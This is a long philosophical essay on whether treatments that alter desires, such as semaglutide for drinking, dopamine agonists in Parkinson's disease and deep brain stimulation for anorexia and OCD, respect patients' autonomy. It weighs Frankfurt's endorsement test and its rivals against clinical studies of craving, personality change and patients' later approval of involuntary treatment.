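Suppose Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes a drug that weakens his craving enough for him to act on his desire to abstain. He wanted to act on that desire, and he hated the craving itself, so both attitudes favour the drug. He held them before taking it, so the drug can't have caused them. Real drugs usually do less. If a drinker who wants to abstain stops at two beers on semaglutide instead of six, his craving is weaker, but he still acts on it.

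Suppose a doctor gives the same drug to the willing addict without telling him what it does. He wanted the craving to move him, so the drug creates a mismatch between the desires he has and the desires he wants to have. The change is imposed, even if his health improves and his family is delighted. Some readers will think this is the test's main merit, and others its main fault. Zürcher and colleagues take the favourable view. They think a cocaine user with a settled social life could want the drug in a way that fits his plans, though they expect this to be rare among people living in desolate conditions. They argue that it would be unjustified paternalism to deny such a patient's capacity to decide merely because addiction plays a part in his wishes. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, also defends Frankfurt's contrast, arguing that both addicts lack control over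 what they do, but only the willing addict's drug use expresses his self.

The wanton addict has no view about which desire should win, so the test gives no result for him. Some of Hendershot's volunteers may also have had no such view.

A man whom Henden interviewed and calls John is harder to classify. When John came out of rehab at 50, his employer had warned him that he would lose his job if he kept drinking, and his doctor that he would probably die. He knew this, but it seemed "dim, distant, blurry", and the thought of life without alcohol was almost unbearable. He bought a litre of vodka and went back to drinking with relief. If a doctor had offered him a drug that afternoon to remove his desire for alcohol, he would quite possibly have refused it.

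Henden thinks many severely addicted people are willing addicts like John, but without the delight Frankfurt described. A person can accept a desire and still be miserable with it, as a dieter may be. On Henden's account, John had come to rely on alcohol to manage his emotions, and this gradually crowded out the feelings that had made other things matter to him. His autonomy was impaired because he could no longer truly want a different life. The endorsement test misses this kind of impairment because John wanted to be moved by the desire that moved him.

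However, John also said that if someone had asked him at 26 whether he would choose a life of constant drunkenness over at least a trial of abstinence, he would have answered "Of course not". This is one man's recollection after eleven years without a drink, but it suggests that a patient may endorse drinking tonight and still reject a life of constant drunkenness, so a clinician should ask about both.

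### What endorses the endorsement?

A second-order volition is itself a desire, so a patient can endorse or resent it too. A man might want his desire for sobriety to determine what he does, yet resent this second-order volition because he thinks he has it only to please his father-in-law. If a desire becomes his own only when a higher-order desire endorses it, the second-order volition needs a third-order desire to endorse it, that desire needs a fourth-order one, and so on.

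In 1971 Frankfurt answered that the series ends when a person identifies decisively with one of his first-order desires. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to go higher doesn't explain why the stopping point has authority. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* reports Frankfurt's later reply that a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total isn't stopping arbitrarily, although the total could still be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt eventually required only that the person be satisfied with a motive, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, treats acceptance as the normal condition of our desires and allows that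 we may accept them "in weary resignation".

This stops the regress, since a person can be at ease with a desire without forming any further desire about it. It also lowers the standard for endorsement, which matters in a clinic. Henden discusses the view of the philosophers Matthews and Kennett that many addicted people give up after years of failed attempts to quit. They have ordinary ideas of a good life but think such a life is no longer open to them. Such a patient no longer resists his craving and may seem to have accepted it. Frankfurt could reply that the patient is still dissatisfied. To find out, a clinician would have to ask what he would want if he thought treatment was likely to work.

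The regress is less of a worry in practice than in theory. Zürcher and colleagues point out that a patient who kept reflecting on his desires at ever higher levels would be unable to decide anything, and a doctor would notice. The bioethicist Tom Beauchamp objects that people make autonomous choices all the time without reflecting on their desires. Zürcher and colleagues reply that the patient need not actually reflect, as long as his desires would cohere if he did.

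### Do higher desires have more authority?

Even if the series ends, the desire at the top may not settle anything. Watson argues that second-order volitions are "simply desires", so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. A person may not care which of his second-order desires wins. He may also have attitudes that sound like principles but come only from his upbringing. Watson's example is someone who still recoils from divorce though he sees no justification for staying married. If he wishes he didn't want to leave, that wish is of a higher order than his desire to leave, but it is further from what he thinks.

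According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Marilyn Friedman objects to the assumption that a "true self" sits at the top of the hierarchy of desires. She proposes that people integrate desires of different orders without giving any order automatic priority. On a view like hers, a lower-order desire can give someone reason to revise a higher-order one. For example, a dieter who wants to want less food might take her persistent hunger as a sign that her target weight is wrong for her.

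Defenders of the hierarchy can argue that it explains why we are less inclined to honour a decision a person makes against his own better judgement than one that fits his conscious values, even if we dislike those values. The explanation, which Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave in similar theories, doesn't require anyone to decide which values are correct. Frankfurt adds that merely having a desire gives a person no reason to satisfy it. He must still decide whether to consider acting on it or to rule it out. This convincingly describes the unwilling addict, but it shows only that the person must take a stand on the desire. His stand could be a judgement about what is worth doing, as Watson thinks it is.

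### Endorsement under pressure

A hypnotist could give someone both a desire and a second-order desire to have it, and that person would pass the test. Frankfurt accepts this consequence. In his view, people become responsible for their characters by identifying with them now, regardless of "the story of how we came to be in the situation". Zürcher and colleagues consider a malicious neurosurgeon who implants a wish in a patient. They hold that the patient is unfree if some part of his earlier self remains and the wish conflicts with it, but free if nothing of that self is left. They admit that this second conclusion is "perhaps even frightening", but defend it on the ground that nobody creates himself and that education too shapes people without their control.

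The philosopher John Christman includes a desire's history in the test, so a desire produced by brainwashing fails. His proposal works poorly for a patient who endorses a desire but not how she acquired it, such as a woman whose parents forced her into treatment at seventeen and who is glad to be sober at thirty.

Stigma is a more common problem for this test than manipulation by a neurosurgeon. It can change what people want, as in the dispute over Ozempic, and what they say they want. The philosophers Foddy and Savulescu, whom Henden cites, doubt addicts who say that they take drugs against their will, because the stigma of drug use gives them a motive to say so. If they are right, some addicts who seem unwilling are in fact willing but give the more respectable answer. Confidentiality may help people answer truthfully, but it does not help when stigma has made someone sincerely wish to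 lose a desire.

Mohamed Ali (2024), in *Smoking & autonomy*, describes a theory on which such a wish may not be autonomous. Someone who grew up where everybody smoked may have absorbed a false picture of smoking, and so may someone who avoids cigarettes because smoking brought illness and early death to the family. The theory is attractive because it treats both people alike, but it is so broad that it would disqualify most people's wishes about most things.

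It seems more useful to separate the pressure that first produced a wish from any pressure that sustains it. For example, a woman whose relatives comment on every meal might want to lose her appetite. If the wish fades during a month away from them, they were sustaining it, and a prescription would mainly serve their preferences. If the wish lasts, it is as much her own as most of what people want, whatever first produced it.

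### Values instead of higher desires

Watson replaces levels of desire with two systems. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with his factual beliefs, lead him to judge what is best to do. His motivational system consists of whatever moves him to act. He is free to the extent that the two agree. His values are the principles and ends he would defend as making up a good life "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment".

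For a clinician, the test is then whether a treatment brings the patient's motives closer to his values. She would ask a drinker what is worth doing with his evenings, a question more about his life than his desires. Watson thinks people usually deliberate this way and that their second-order volitions follow from the judgments they reach. A father who judges that he should spend the evening with his children has the same reasons to want his desire to do so to prevail over his other desires.

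Watson also answers the regress by arguing that a person can reject some of his values only from the standpoint of others, so he can never step outside all of them at once and ask for a further endorsement. On this view, a drug that helps the resigned addict towards sobriety is welcome if he still thinks sobriety is the better life, even though he has stopped fighting his craving.

The test's weak point is the difficulty of identifying a person's values. Watson grants that it is "something of a fiction" to suppose that most people have coherent, articulate conceptions of the good. He also thinks that someone torn badly enough between standpoints may have none. Henden argues that drug use can become a lasting value because it gives some people a daily structure, a circle of friends and an identity. If so, reflection in a cool moment won't reveal a sober self hidden by the addiction.

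In *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) use a rationalist account of endorsement, on which a person endorses a desire if she maintains it because she believes its object is valuable or would be good for her. A clinician can check the belief behind the desire. For example, a smoker might endorse his craving because cigarettes steady his nerves. According to Mohamed Ali, nicotine improves mood and concentration mainly by relieving withdrawal. If the smoker learned this and stopped endorsing the craving, that would show his endorsement had rested on a mistake. Until he learns it, he still counts as endorsing the craving, because Maslen and colleagues judge endorsement by the reasons people believe they have. They add that there may be good reasons not to respect some choices that people endorse in this way.

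### Conflict at one time and conflict over time

Henden uses the term "mismatch theories" for accounts on which addiction impairs autonomy by separating what people do from what they truly want. In synchronic theories, this conflict exists at the moment of choice. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to abstain even while he takes the drug, so a clinician would find the conflict by asking him at that moment.

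In diachronic theories, the conflict is between what the person wants at different times. Neil Levy's version relies on hyperbolic discounting, a model of how people devalue rewards that lie in the future. Mohamed Ali gives the formula as

present value = V / (1 + k × delay),

where V is what the reward would be worth immediately and k measures impatience. Suppose a drink at eight in the evening is worth 30 to a man when it is in front of him, and a clear head at eight the next morning is worth 100 when he has it. Let k be 0.5 per hour. At eight in the morning on the day of the drink, the drink is twelve hours away and worth 30 / 7, or about 4.3. The clear head is twenty-four hours away and worth 100 / 13, or about 7.7, so he intends to stay sober. At eight in the evening the drink is worth 30 and the clear head 100 / 7, about 14.3, so he drinks. His preference reverses roughly three hours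 before the drink. If he discounted the future at a constant rate, the ratio between the two values would stay the same all day and he would never change his mind.

This man may have no conflict at any single moment. In the morning he wants to be sober and wants that desire to guide what he does, and in the evening he wants to drink and thinks drinking is best. A clinician who asked him only once, at either time, would find no conflict. Levy locates the impairment in the man's failure to act on the long-standing preferences that hold his life together. Foddy and Savulescu reply that people without addictions reverse their preferences all the time, and that a theory that counts them all as non-autonomous sets too high a standard for autonomy. Henden objects instead that theories like Levy's assume the values a person had before the addiction are still the central ones.

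Frankfurt's later work helps somewhat with conflict between desires over time. Frankfurt says that to care about something is to want to keep wanting it and to be disposed to renew the desire if it fades. This disposition shows in behaviour. A man who pours away his whisky every Sunday and changes his route home to avoid the bar is maintaining his desire for sobriety, even if he buys another bottle on Friday. He may take no comparable steps in advance to protect his desire to drink.

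### Withdrawal, craving and calm

Experiments support the idea that patients' answers depend on when someone asks. Biernacki, Lopez-Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, studied 29 people on methadone, testing most of them both shortly after a dose and about a day later, when craving was higher. Participants bid up to $15 for snacks and consumer goods, with a real chance of getting them. They had already rated how much each item made them think of drugs. When a person's craving rose, bids for drug-related items rose more than bids for other items. The effect was modest. Going from no craving to the top of the scale raised the bid for a strongly drug-related item by about $1.20 more than the bid for an unrelated one, or by about 80 cents more after the researchers adjusted for the day of testing.

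Withdrawal may also make people more impatient. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review, describes an experiment by Giordano and colleagues on 13 outpatients treated for opioid dependence. The patients discounted future money and future heroin more steeply five days after a dose of buprenorphine, when they were in withdrawal, than two hours after one. In the drinker's case, doubling k from 0.5 to 1 would move his change of mind from about three hours before the drink to about four. But 13 other people dropped out of the experiment, and as the review's title indicates, other studies don't consistently find this effect.

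Clinicians can't simply rely on what patients say when they are calm, because calm patients misjudge too. The Psychologist reports on research by Badger and colleagues (2007) in which patients who were craving valued an immediate extra dose of buprenorphine at $75. The researchers concluded that addicted people underestimate the effects of deprivation when they aren't deprived. A calm patient who turns down a craving drug because he expects to cope may therefore be underestimating the craving he will face. This problem isn't limited to addiction. In Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger*, people chose a snack for the following week, and their hunger at the time affected their choice.

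These experiments show that people value things differently in different states, but none of them measured second-order desires. It is reasonable to infer that what people want to want shifts as well. If so, a patient could reject his craving after his morning dose, defend it in the evening and beg to be rid of it the next day in withdrawal.

We also can't assume that one of these answers comes from the illness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several critics of Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness. Edwina Barvosa-Carter, for example, thinks ambivalence is an unavoidable part of many decisions, especially for people of mixed race who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. A drinker may value both the company in the bar and his evenings at home, and a drug that ended his ambivalence would make him stop caring about one of them.

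### Deep brain stimulation for anorexia

Addicted people often disown their craving, whereas people with anorexia nervosa may defend the self-starvation that can kill them. Maslen and colleagues argue that an addict who no longer enjoys a drug rarely has another reason to value taking it. But someone with anorexia may get no pleasure from losing weight and still think thinness is worth pursuing. Henden would dispute the claim about addicts, since he thinks drugs offer many of them more than pleasure. But the claim about anorexia alone makes it ethically awkward to give these patients a treatment that increases their desire for food.

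Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is one such possibility. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and doctors can then adjust the current or switch it off. DBS is an experimental treatment for anorexia. Maslen and colleagues describe an early study of six patients who had been ill for 18 years on average. After nine months, three had a body mass index above their historical baseline. The researchers attributed this to better mood and less anxiety, which they thought had helped ordinary treatment to work. Stimulation at other sites might act more directly on the desire to eat, and binge eating is a possible side effect of DBS for Parkinson's disease.

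Maslen and colleagues draw on a review by Park and colleagues, who suggest that patients with anorexia can want food without liking it. In tests of reaction time, patients seem drawn to some foods without being aware of it, yet they don't enjoy eating them. Stimulation that strengthened only the wanting could leave a patient reaching for food that gives her no pleasure. Stimulation that made food pleasant might restore the usual link between wanting and liking. Neither kind of stimulation would necessarily change what she thinks about being thin.

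The same stimulation can therefore pass the endorsement test for one patient and fail it for another. One patient in early recovery has decided that staying alive matters more than being thin. She has agreed to eat larger meals but can't do it when the plate arrives. A stronger desire for food would help her do what she already thinks best, so she would welcome it. Another patient still believes that thinness is good for her. The stimulation would make her want to eat while she hated herself for eating, and she might gain weight without changing her view of her body. One research team has warned that this could be a "psychological hell", although nobody had reported such a case when Maslen's paper was published.

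Doctors might instead try to weaken the compulsion to lose weight. A patient who started dieting to become thin can keep dieting out of habit after she has stopped caring about thinness. Weakening that habit would bring her motivation closer to what she endorses, but it would have the opposite effect on a patient who still endorses losing weight.

Another option is to strengthen self-control without changing the desires. Maslen and colleagues think this could only promote autonomy, because the patient decides whether to use the control. That seems too optimistic, since Park and colleagues also suggest that people with anorexia use deliberate control to suppress their unconscious wanting of rich food. If so, better control might help a patient who values thinness to starve herself more effectively. This would pass the endorsement test, because she would be doing what she wanted to be moved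 to do. Anyone who finds that result unacceptable needs a standard of welfare in addition to endorsement.

Stimulation aimed at anxiety seems gentler, since it leaves the patient's desires mostly unchanged. Anxiety can make it very hard for a patient to eat, and can make her believe she is fat even when she knows her weight is low. Relieving it might let her act on her own judgement. But in an interview that Maslen and colleagues quote, a patient said she couldn't accept even a magic wand that removed her anorexia, "because it was my identity".

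Maslen and colleagues argue against dismissing such an answer as a symptom. Following the philosopher Jillian Craigie, they argue that it is circular to call the importance a patient gives to thinness pathological only because it appears among the diagnostic criteria. They advise doctors to follow the pattern and stability of a patient's preferences over time, on and off stimulation, rather than look for one authentic self.

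### The evidence a clinician would need

Endorsement works best as a test for urges that a patient consistently disowns when asked. Zürcher and colleagues describe a patient who refuses an operation because of a phobia of general anaesthesia, although he understands the operation and knows that his fear is irrational. His refusal alone would look like an informed decision, but a doctor who asked whether he wanted his fear to determine his choice would learn that he didn't, and that he would welcome help with it. The same question would have identified the Parkinson's patient's gambling as an intrusion if he objected to the urge, even if he had been winning.

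The philosopher Ahlin objects that nobody can reliably detect endorsement with current brain imaging and psychology. Zürcher and colleagues answer that a well-conducted conversation is enough, and that it would be absurd to overrule a patient's considered answer because of a scan. They are right about second-order desires, which a patient can usually put into words. But the test also requires the clinician to know what is moving the patient to act, and conversation is less reliable for that, as with the cocaine users who misjudged how often they were pressing each button. So a clinician would want records of what the patient did, such as a drinking diary checked against a blood marker, as well as the patient's own account.

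To learn which desires a patient wants to be moved by, a clinician would need to ask him on several days and record when he last took the drug or a dose of medication. She would ask him out of his family's hearing, and ask why he holds his view, in case it depends on a belief she can correct. Any steps he has taken to protect one desire against another would count for more than a single statement.

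Researchers could collect some of this with little extra work. Patients in the trials of semaglutide for alcohol use disorder already filled in a five-item craving questionnaire. Before the first injection, researchers could also have asked whether patients wanted to act on the craving and whether they wanted to be rid of it. The answers would have given a first indication of how many wanted the change the drug was meant to produce.

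## When the treatment changes the person who judges it

A drug that changes what someone wants could also change her view of what is worth wanting. Her later approval of the change would then be an effect of the drug too.

In *Losing Meaning*, Leuenberger (2021) retells the psychiatrist Peter Kramer's case of Sam, who took Prozac for depression. Sam lost his rough edges and his interest in pornographic videos, and felt this as a loss. Yet the style he had defended for years now seemed to him "not a part of him but an illness". His tastes had changed, and so had the standard by which he judged them. Before Prozac he would presumably have rejected the new standard, and it is hard to say which Sam was better placed to judge.

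Later approval can still be good evidence. Suppose a treatment benefits 60 of every 100 patients, by whatever measure. If it doesn't affect their judgement, perhaps 54 of those 60 will later approve of it, along with 8 of the 40 it didn't help. A patient who approves then has an 87 per cent chance (54 in 62) of having benefited. Now suppose the treatment also makes people content with whatever state they are in, so that 36 of the 40 approve as well. The chance falls to 60 per cent (54 in 90), the same as for any treated patient. Approval is evidence of benefit only if patients would have been less likely to approve had the change been bad for them.

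### Urges from Parkinson's drugs

Dopamine agonists such as pramipexole, which treat Parkinson's disease, are a well-studied example of drugs that create desires patients did not seek. Some patients start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, and doctors call these conditions impulse control disorders. Parkinson's destroys the dopamine cells that serve movement, while those that serve reward survive better in the early years. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) describes the "dopamine overdose" hypothesis, in which a dose that restores movement also overstimulates the healthier reward circuits.

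The review *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease* reports that Weintraub and colleagues found such a disorder in 17.1 per cent of patients taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent of those not taking one. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years and estimated that 46 per cent of the 306 who had no disorder at the start would develop one within five years. The estimate was 51.5 per cent for people who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 per cent for those who never had, though the second group was small. Much of the gap between the two studies arises because Weintraub's team counted people who had a disorder at the time, while Corvol's counted anyone who developed one over five years.

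Corvol and colleagues did not assign the drugs at random. But disorders were more common with higher doses and longer use, and gradually resolved after patients stopped the drug, so agonists very probably cause many of them. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that estimates range from 2.2 to 7 per cent for gambling, 0.4 to 5.7 per cent for compulsive shopping and 1.9 to 22.8 per cent for compulsive sexual behaviour. They attribute the width of the last range partly to the lack of a validated questionnaire.

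Some patients are appalled by desires they develop during treatment. One man on increasing doses of pramipexole adopted cats and then felt an uncontrollable urge to kill them, which distressed and confused him. The endorsement test gives a clear result in his case because his desires had changed but his judgement of them had not.

Many other patients don't regard their behaviour as a problem. Scanferla and Djamshidian treat this as impaired awareness. Sometimes it must be, but a doctor can't infer that from the patient's answer alone. A retired man who says he enjoys the casino and can afford it may lack insight, or he may endorse his gambling.

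We have some reason to distrust his answer, because agonists seem to affect judgement as well as desire. In the beads task, participants see beads drawn from one of two containers with different mixtures of colours, and decide when they have seen enough to say which container it is. Patients with impulse control disorders decide on less evidence than other patients. Agonists worsen this tendency, while patients who don't take them do about as well as healthy people. Agonists also make people learn less from punishment, so a gambler who takes them may learn less from his losses and be poorly placed to say whether gambling is good for him.

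A few patients come to crave the treatment itself. In dopamine dysregulation syndrome, people take more Parkinson's medication than they need to control their movement symptoms, hoard it and press their doctors for higher doses, even when it causes disabling involuntary movements. Estimates of its frequency range from 2.2 to 10.4 per cent. A doctor who took patients' enthusiasm for a drug as proof that it suited them would mistake these cases for successes.

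### What relatives notice, and what happens after stopping

Doctors often ask a relative as well, because they assume that patients under-report. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. In a Swiss study of 64 patients and their carers, Baumann-Vogel and colleagues found that carers reported more hypersexuality and more compulsive use of medication than the patients did. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026) used the Swiss study's questionnaire and a second one with 42 Scandinavian pairs and found no consistent difference. When the answers differed, patients tended to report more. Five patients scored above the threshold for a disorder, but only two of their carers agreed.

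Patients chose their own carers for the Scandinavian study, and more than half of the participants had no complete carer data, so the study may have missed the families with the most to hide. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that patients are unaware of their urges, since some appear to know about them and hide them from their families. Neither questionnaire can establish whether patients mind having the urges, which is a separate question from whether they notice them.

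Taking him off the drug and asking again may not settle that. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that stopping the agonist relieves symptoms in roughly 40 to 80 per cent of patients, though psychiatric symptoms often last for weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause a withdrawal syndrome and worsen movement. *Behavioural and trait changes in parkinsonian patients with impulse control disorder* describes a trial, REIN-PD, in which researchers switched 50 patients from an agonist to levodopa, the other main drug for Parkinson's disease. Twelve weeks later, their compulsive behaviour had clearly decreased, but the anxiety, anger and obsessive traits that had set them apart from other patients at the start had not. The trial had no group that stayed on the agonist, so some of the improvement may have come from time or attention.

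Many patients keep taking the agonist despite the urges. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD* reports second interviews with 28 patients, a little over a year after the first. Half had improved, six were much the same and eight were worse. Only one of the 23 taking an agonist had stopped completely. The other 22 may have decided that being able to move was worth the urges, or the drug may have influenced that decision too.

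It would be more useful to know whether patients who defended their gambling while on the drug disowned it after they stopped taking the drug. We can't learn that from scales that count urges and behaviour.

### Becoming more oneself

The best interviews about such changes of view are with people who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). OCD fills people's days with intrusive thoughts and with rituals, such as washing or checking, that they usually know are excessive. They want treatment to change how they think and act. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they hadn't changed as a person, and one felt less herself.

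A man the researchers call Adrian had the most dramatic result. He had been ill since he was 13, and he estimated that stimulation removed about 95 per cent of his compulsions. He became open and talkative, enjoyed dinners with friends, and switched from listening to the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He was delighted, and thought he was now the man he would have been without OCD. His wife was glad that he suffered less, but felt "This is not the man I married". He talked to strangers in shops and didn't notice when he annoyed people, and she no longer liked going out with him. When doctors tried other stimulation settings, his compulsions came back immediately.

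Neither Adrian nor his wife is an ideal judge of the change. Adrian may be too carefree to notice the harm he does, since several patients reported becoming more careless in general. His wife has to live with the result, and she never knew him without OCD. Adrian pointed to habits he shared with his father as evidence that the new behaviour was his own. Nine of the patients compared themselves with how they had been before the illness, which is difficult for someone who fell ill as a child.

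Liking a change is also different from recognising oneself in it. A patient called Janet became more assertive, lost friends and took less interest in other people. She disliked some of this, yet on balance thought it was who she really was, and that OCD had made her too accommodating. Another woman found that stimulation raised her sex drive so much that it felt "as if there was someone standing next to me". Her therapist adjusted the settings and the feeling went away. Frankfurt's test is about which desires each woman wants to act on, so it wouldn't capture that Janet saw changes she disliked as part of who she was.

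Mania is a clearer case of distorted approval, since a patient can be very happy with a state that is ruining his life. In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who could move well but was manic with the stimulation on, and was lucid but severely disabled with it off. His doctors switched it off, judged him competent to decide, and asked him which he wanted. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. Because he was lucid when he endorsed the manic state, his answer carries far more weight than anything he said while manic.

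Most DBS patients never get that opportunity. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* that someone taking tablets decides each day whether to continue, often when the last dose has worn off. Stimulation is often continuous, so the patient judges it while under its influence and has to act to stop it. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because weekly semaglutide never fully wears off between doses and in this respect resembles stimulation more than a daily tablet.

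### How common are personality changes?

Gilbert and colleagues argue that ethicists have built a large debate about DBS and personality on very little evidence. By their count, only 12.5 per cent of primary studies provided significant evidence of a link between DBS and changes in personality, identity or related traits. The primary studies also lacked control groups, so apparent effects of stimulation might come from the difficulty of adjusting to recovery, or from psychiatric symptoms that the original illness had masked.

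The interviews with OCD patients don't answer this criticism. De Haan and colleagues deliberately chose a varied group, so 13 out of 18 isn't an estimate of how often patients feel more themselves. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (Acevedo, Castle and colleagues, 2023) reports similar accounts of a self re-emerging. But it draws on interviews with only six patients, all of whom had responded to treatment, and six family members. Even among them, one patient and two relatives saw little change.

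Reports from Parkinson's disease, where patients want better movement rather than a new outlook, are more negative. Schüpbach and colleagues found that 19 of 29 patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. Two studies reviewed by de Haan and colleagues suggest that patients can miss changes others see. In one, relatives of 40 patients said the patients had become less likely to think before acting, while the patients rated themselves as unchanged. In the other, 6 of 27 patients thought their personality had changed, while 10 of their carers thought the patient's personality had changed.

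Pugh and colleagues agree that such changes are probably rare, but doubt that it matters much whether the current causes them directly. Whether it does would also be hard to find out. If a patient's symptoms and personality both change when the current is on and change back when it is off, the new personality could be due to the stimulation or to the relief of symptoms. To separate the two, researchers would need patients who had recovered just as well without DBS, but surgeons usually offer DBS only when other treatments have failed.

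But the cause does matter for endorsement. If a woman becomes outspoken because she is no longer terrified, that is close to what she asked for. If the current made her outspoken by weakening her inhibitions, it did more than she asked for, and her earlier consent is weaker evidence of whether she would have wanted that change.

Patients who say they have become "a different person" rarely mean it literally. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, distinguishes being the same individual over time from having the same character. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that being the same individual requires enough memories, intentions, beliefs and desires to carry over from day to day, and DBS is very unlikely to disrupt enough of them to make someone a different individual. So Adrian is still the same person when he approves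 of his treatment, and the only worry is that the treatment has influenced his verdict.

### The "thank you" theory

Psychiatrists who treat people against their will have long hoped that their patients would later be grateful. Alan Stone, who taught law and psychiatry at Harvard, built a theory on this hope in *Mental Health and Law* (1975). He thought the law should authorise involuntary treatment only if five conditions were met. Doctors must be able to diagnose a severe mental illness reliably, the patient must face major distress soon if untreated, and an effective treatment must be available. The illness must also have impaired the patient's ability to decide about treatment, and the treatment must be one that a reasonable person would accept. Stone called this the "thank you" theory because a patient treated under these conditions ought to be thankful after recovering.

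The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had made a similar suggestion about children in 1972, that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will come to see the point of the restrictions.

Stone's conditions apply before treatment, so nobody has to wait for the patient's thanks. But the theory's appeal depends on correctly predicting the patient's gratitude, and a treatment that alters the mind might produce gratitude whether or not it helped the patient. The theory also becomes impossible to refute if a doctor takes thanks as a sign of recovery and continued objection as a symptom, because nothing the patient says can then count against the treatment.

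Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed 433 patients, some of them voluntary, within two days of their admission to two American psychiatric hospitals, and interviewed 267 of them again four to eight weeks after discharge. Of those who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 52 per cent now said they had needed to be. Only 5 per cent of the others had changed their minds in the opposite direction. But patients who had felt coerced at admission still felt they had been, and they weren't grateful, even if they now thought they had needed the hospital.

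This counts against a theory named after gratitude, but it makes the patients' revised opinions more credible. If treatment had only made them more agreeable, they would probably have objected less to the coercion too.

Priebe and colleagues conducted two much larger studies of people admitted involuntarily. In England, 40 per cent of those interviewed after a year considered their admission justified. In eleven European countries, the share who thought their admission had been right ranged by country from 39 to 71 per cent after one month and from 46 to 86 per cent after three months. An earlier review by Katsakou and Priebe found a range of 33 to 81 per cent. The wording of the question explains some of this spread, since a patient may think that she needed help but that it was wrong to lock her up.

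The missing patients could change these figures considerably. The English study began with 1,570 patients. The researchers interviewed half of them in the first week and, a year later, 51 per cent of that half, so only about a quarter of the patients answered the question. The 40 per cent who approved were about 10 per cent of everyone admitted, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if none of the missing patients would have approved, to about 85 per cent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but people who resent a hospital seem less likely to agree to an interview, so 40 per cent may well be too high. The European study kept a larger share of its patients, 1,613 of 2,326, for three months.

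Forced medication is more relevant to changed desires than admission is. Schwartz and colleagues (1988) asked 24 patients who had been medicated against their will, and 17 said that the doctors had been right to override them and should do so again if necessary. The result is striking, but the group was very small, and the patients were about to leave a hospital whose staff had power over them.

Owen and colleagues (2009) came closest to testing whether approval reflects recovery. They followed psychiatric inpatients who had lacked decision-making capacity on admission. Of those who had regained it after a month, 83 per cent approved of the decision others had made for them. Patients who had not regained capacity were less likely to approve, although they too had been treated, so the treatment didn't make everyone content. Those patients may have had other reasons to object, such as having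 improved less, but if approval is any guide to benefit, it should depend on how much patients improve.

### How the desire came about

In all these studies, patients judge the outcome. Christman's test and one from the philosopher Alfred Mele also assess the process.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman proposes that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Nothing may be inhibiting her self-reflection, which must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work, Christman asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on how she came to have it.

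Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has come, over many years, to value hard work. Beth is just as gifted but prefers a more varied life, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now endorses her devotion to work as fully as Ann does, so she would pass Frankfurt's test. But Mele thinks Beth is less autonomous than Ann, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to control her mental life, including her ability to assess and revise her values.

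On Mele's account, roughly, someone is compelled to have an attitude if it came from this kind of bypassing and she is practically unable to shed it. But she isn't compelled if she arranged the bypassing herself, or if she has or once had other attitudes that support her identifying with the new one. Those supporting attitudes don't count if someone planted them in the same way.

The exceptions are essential for medicine because a drug always bypasses reasoning. Leuenberger calls an intervention direct if it alters mental states physically, without going through the patient's mental faculties. A conversation with a friend is indirect because the listener can weigh what she hears. By this definition, baclofen bypassed Ameisen's reasoning just as pramipexole bypassed the gambler's. If bypassing reasoning were enough to make a change foreign, no one could use a drug to become more like the person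 he wanted to be.

Ameisen passes both tests easily. He raised the dose himself in order to lose his craving, so he was watching the process and didn't resist it, and he had arranged the bypassing. (Christman and Mele were writing about desires a person has, so for a craving that goes away, one has to ask about its loss instead.)

The gambler probably fails both. If someone had told him in the first week that his tablets were giving him an urge to gamble, he would presumably have objected, although Christman's conditions require that he answer when the drug isn't impairing his reflection. He had agreed to take the tablets to help him move. A printed warning wouldn't change this, because accepting the risk of an urge isn't the same as asking for one. The warning still matters, because it can help a patient get rid of a desire she would otherwise be stuck with. Claire could have ended her urges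 years earlier if she had known their cause.

The man who drank less on dulaglutide is harder to classify, since he neither asked for the change nor resisted it. In such cases, the verdict depends on what a patient valued before the first injection. If the man already cared about his health, that would support the claim that he identifies with the change on Mele's account, and he might well not have resisted if a doctor had explained what was happening. But another patient might have built his friendships around drinking and be sorry to lose the taste for it.

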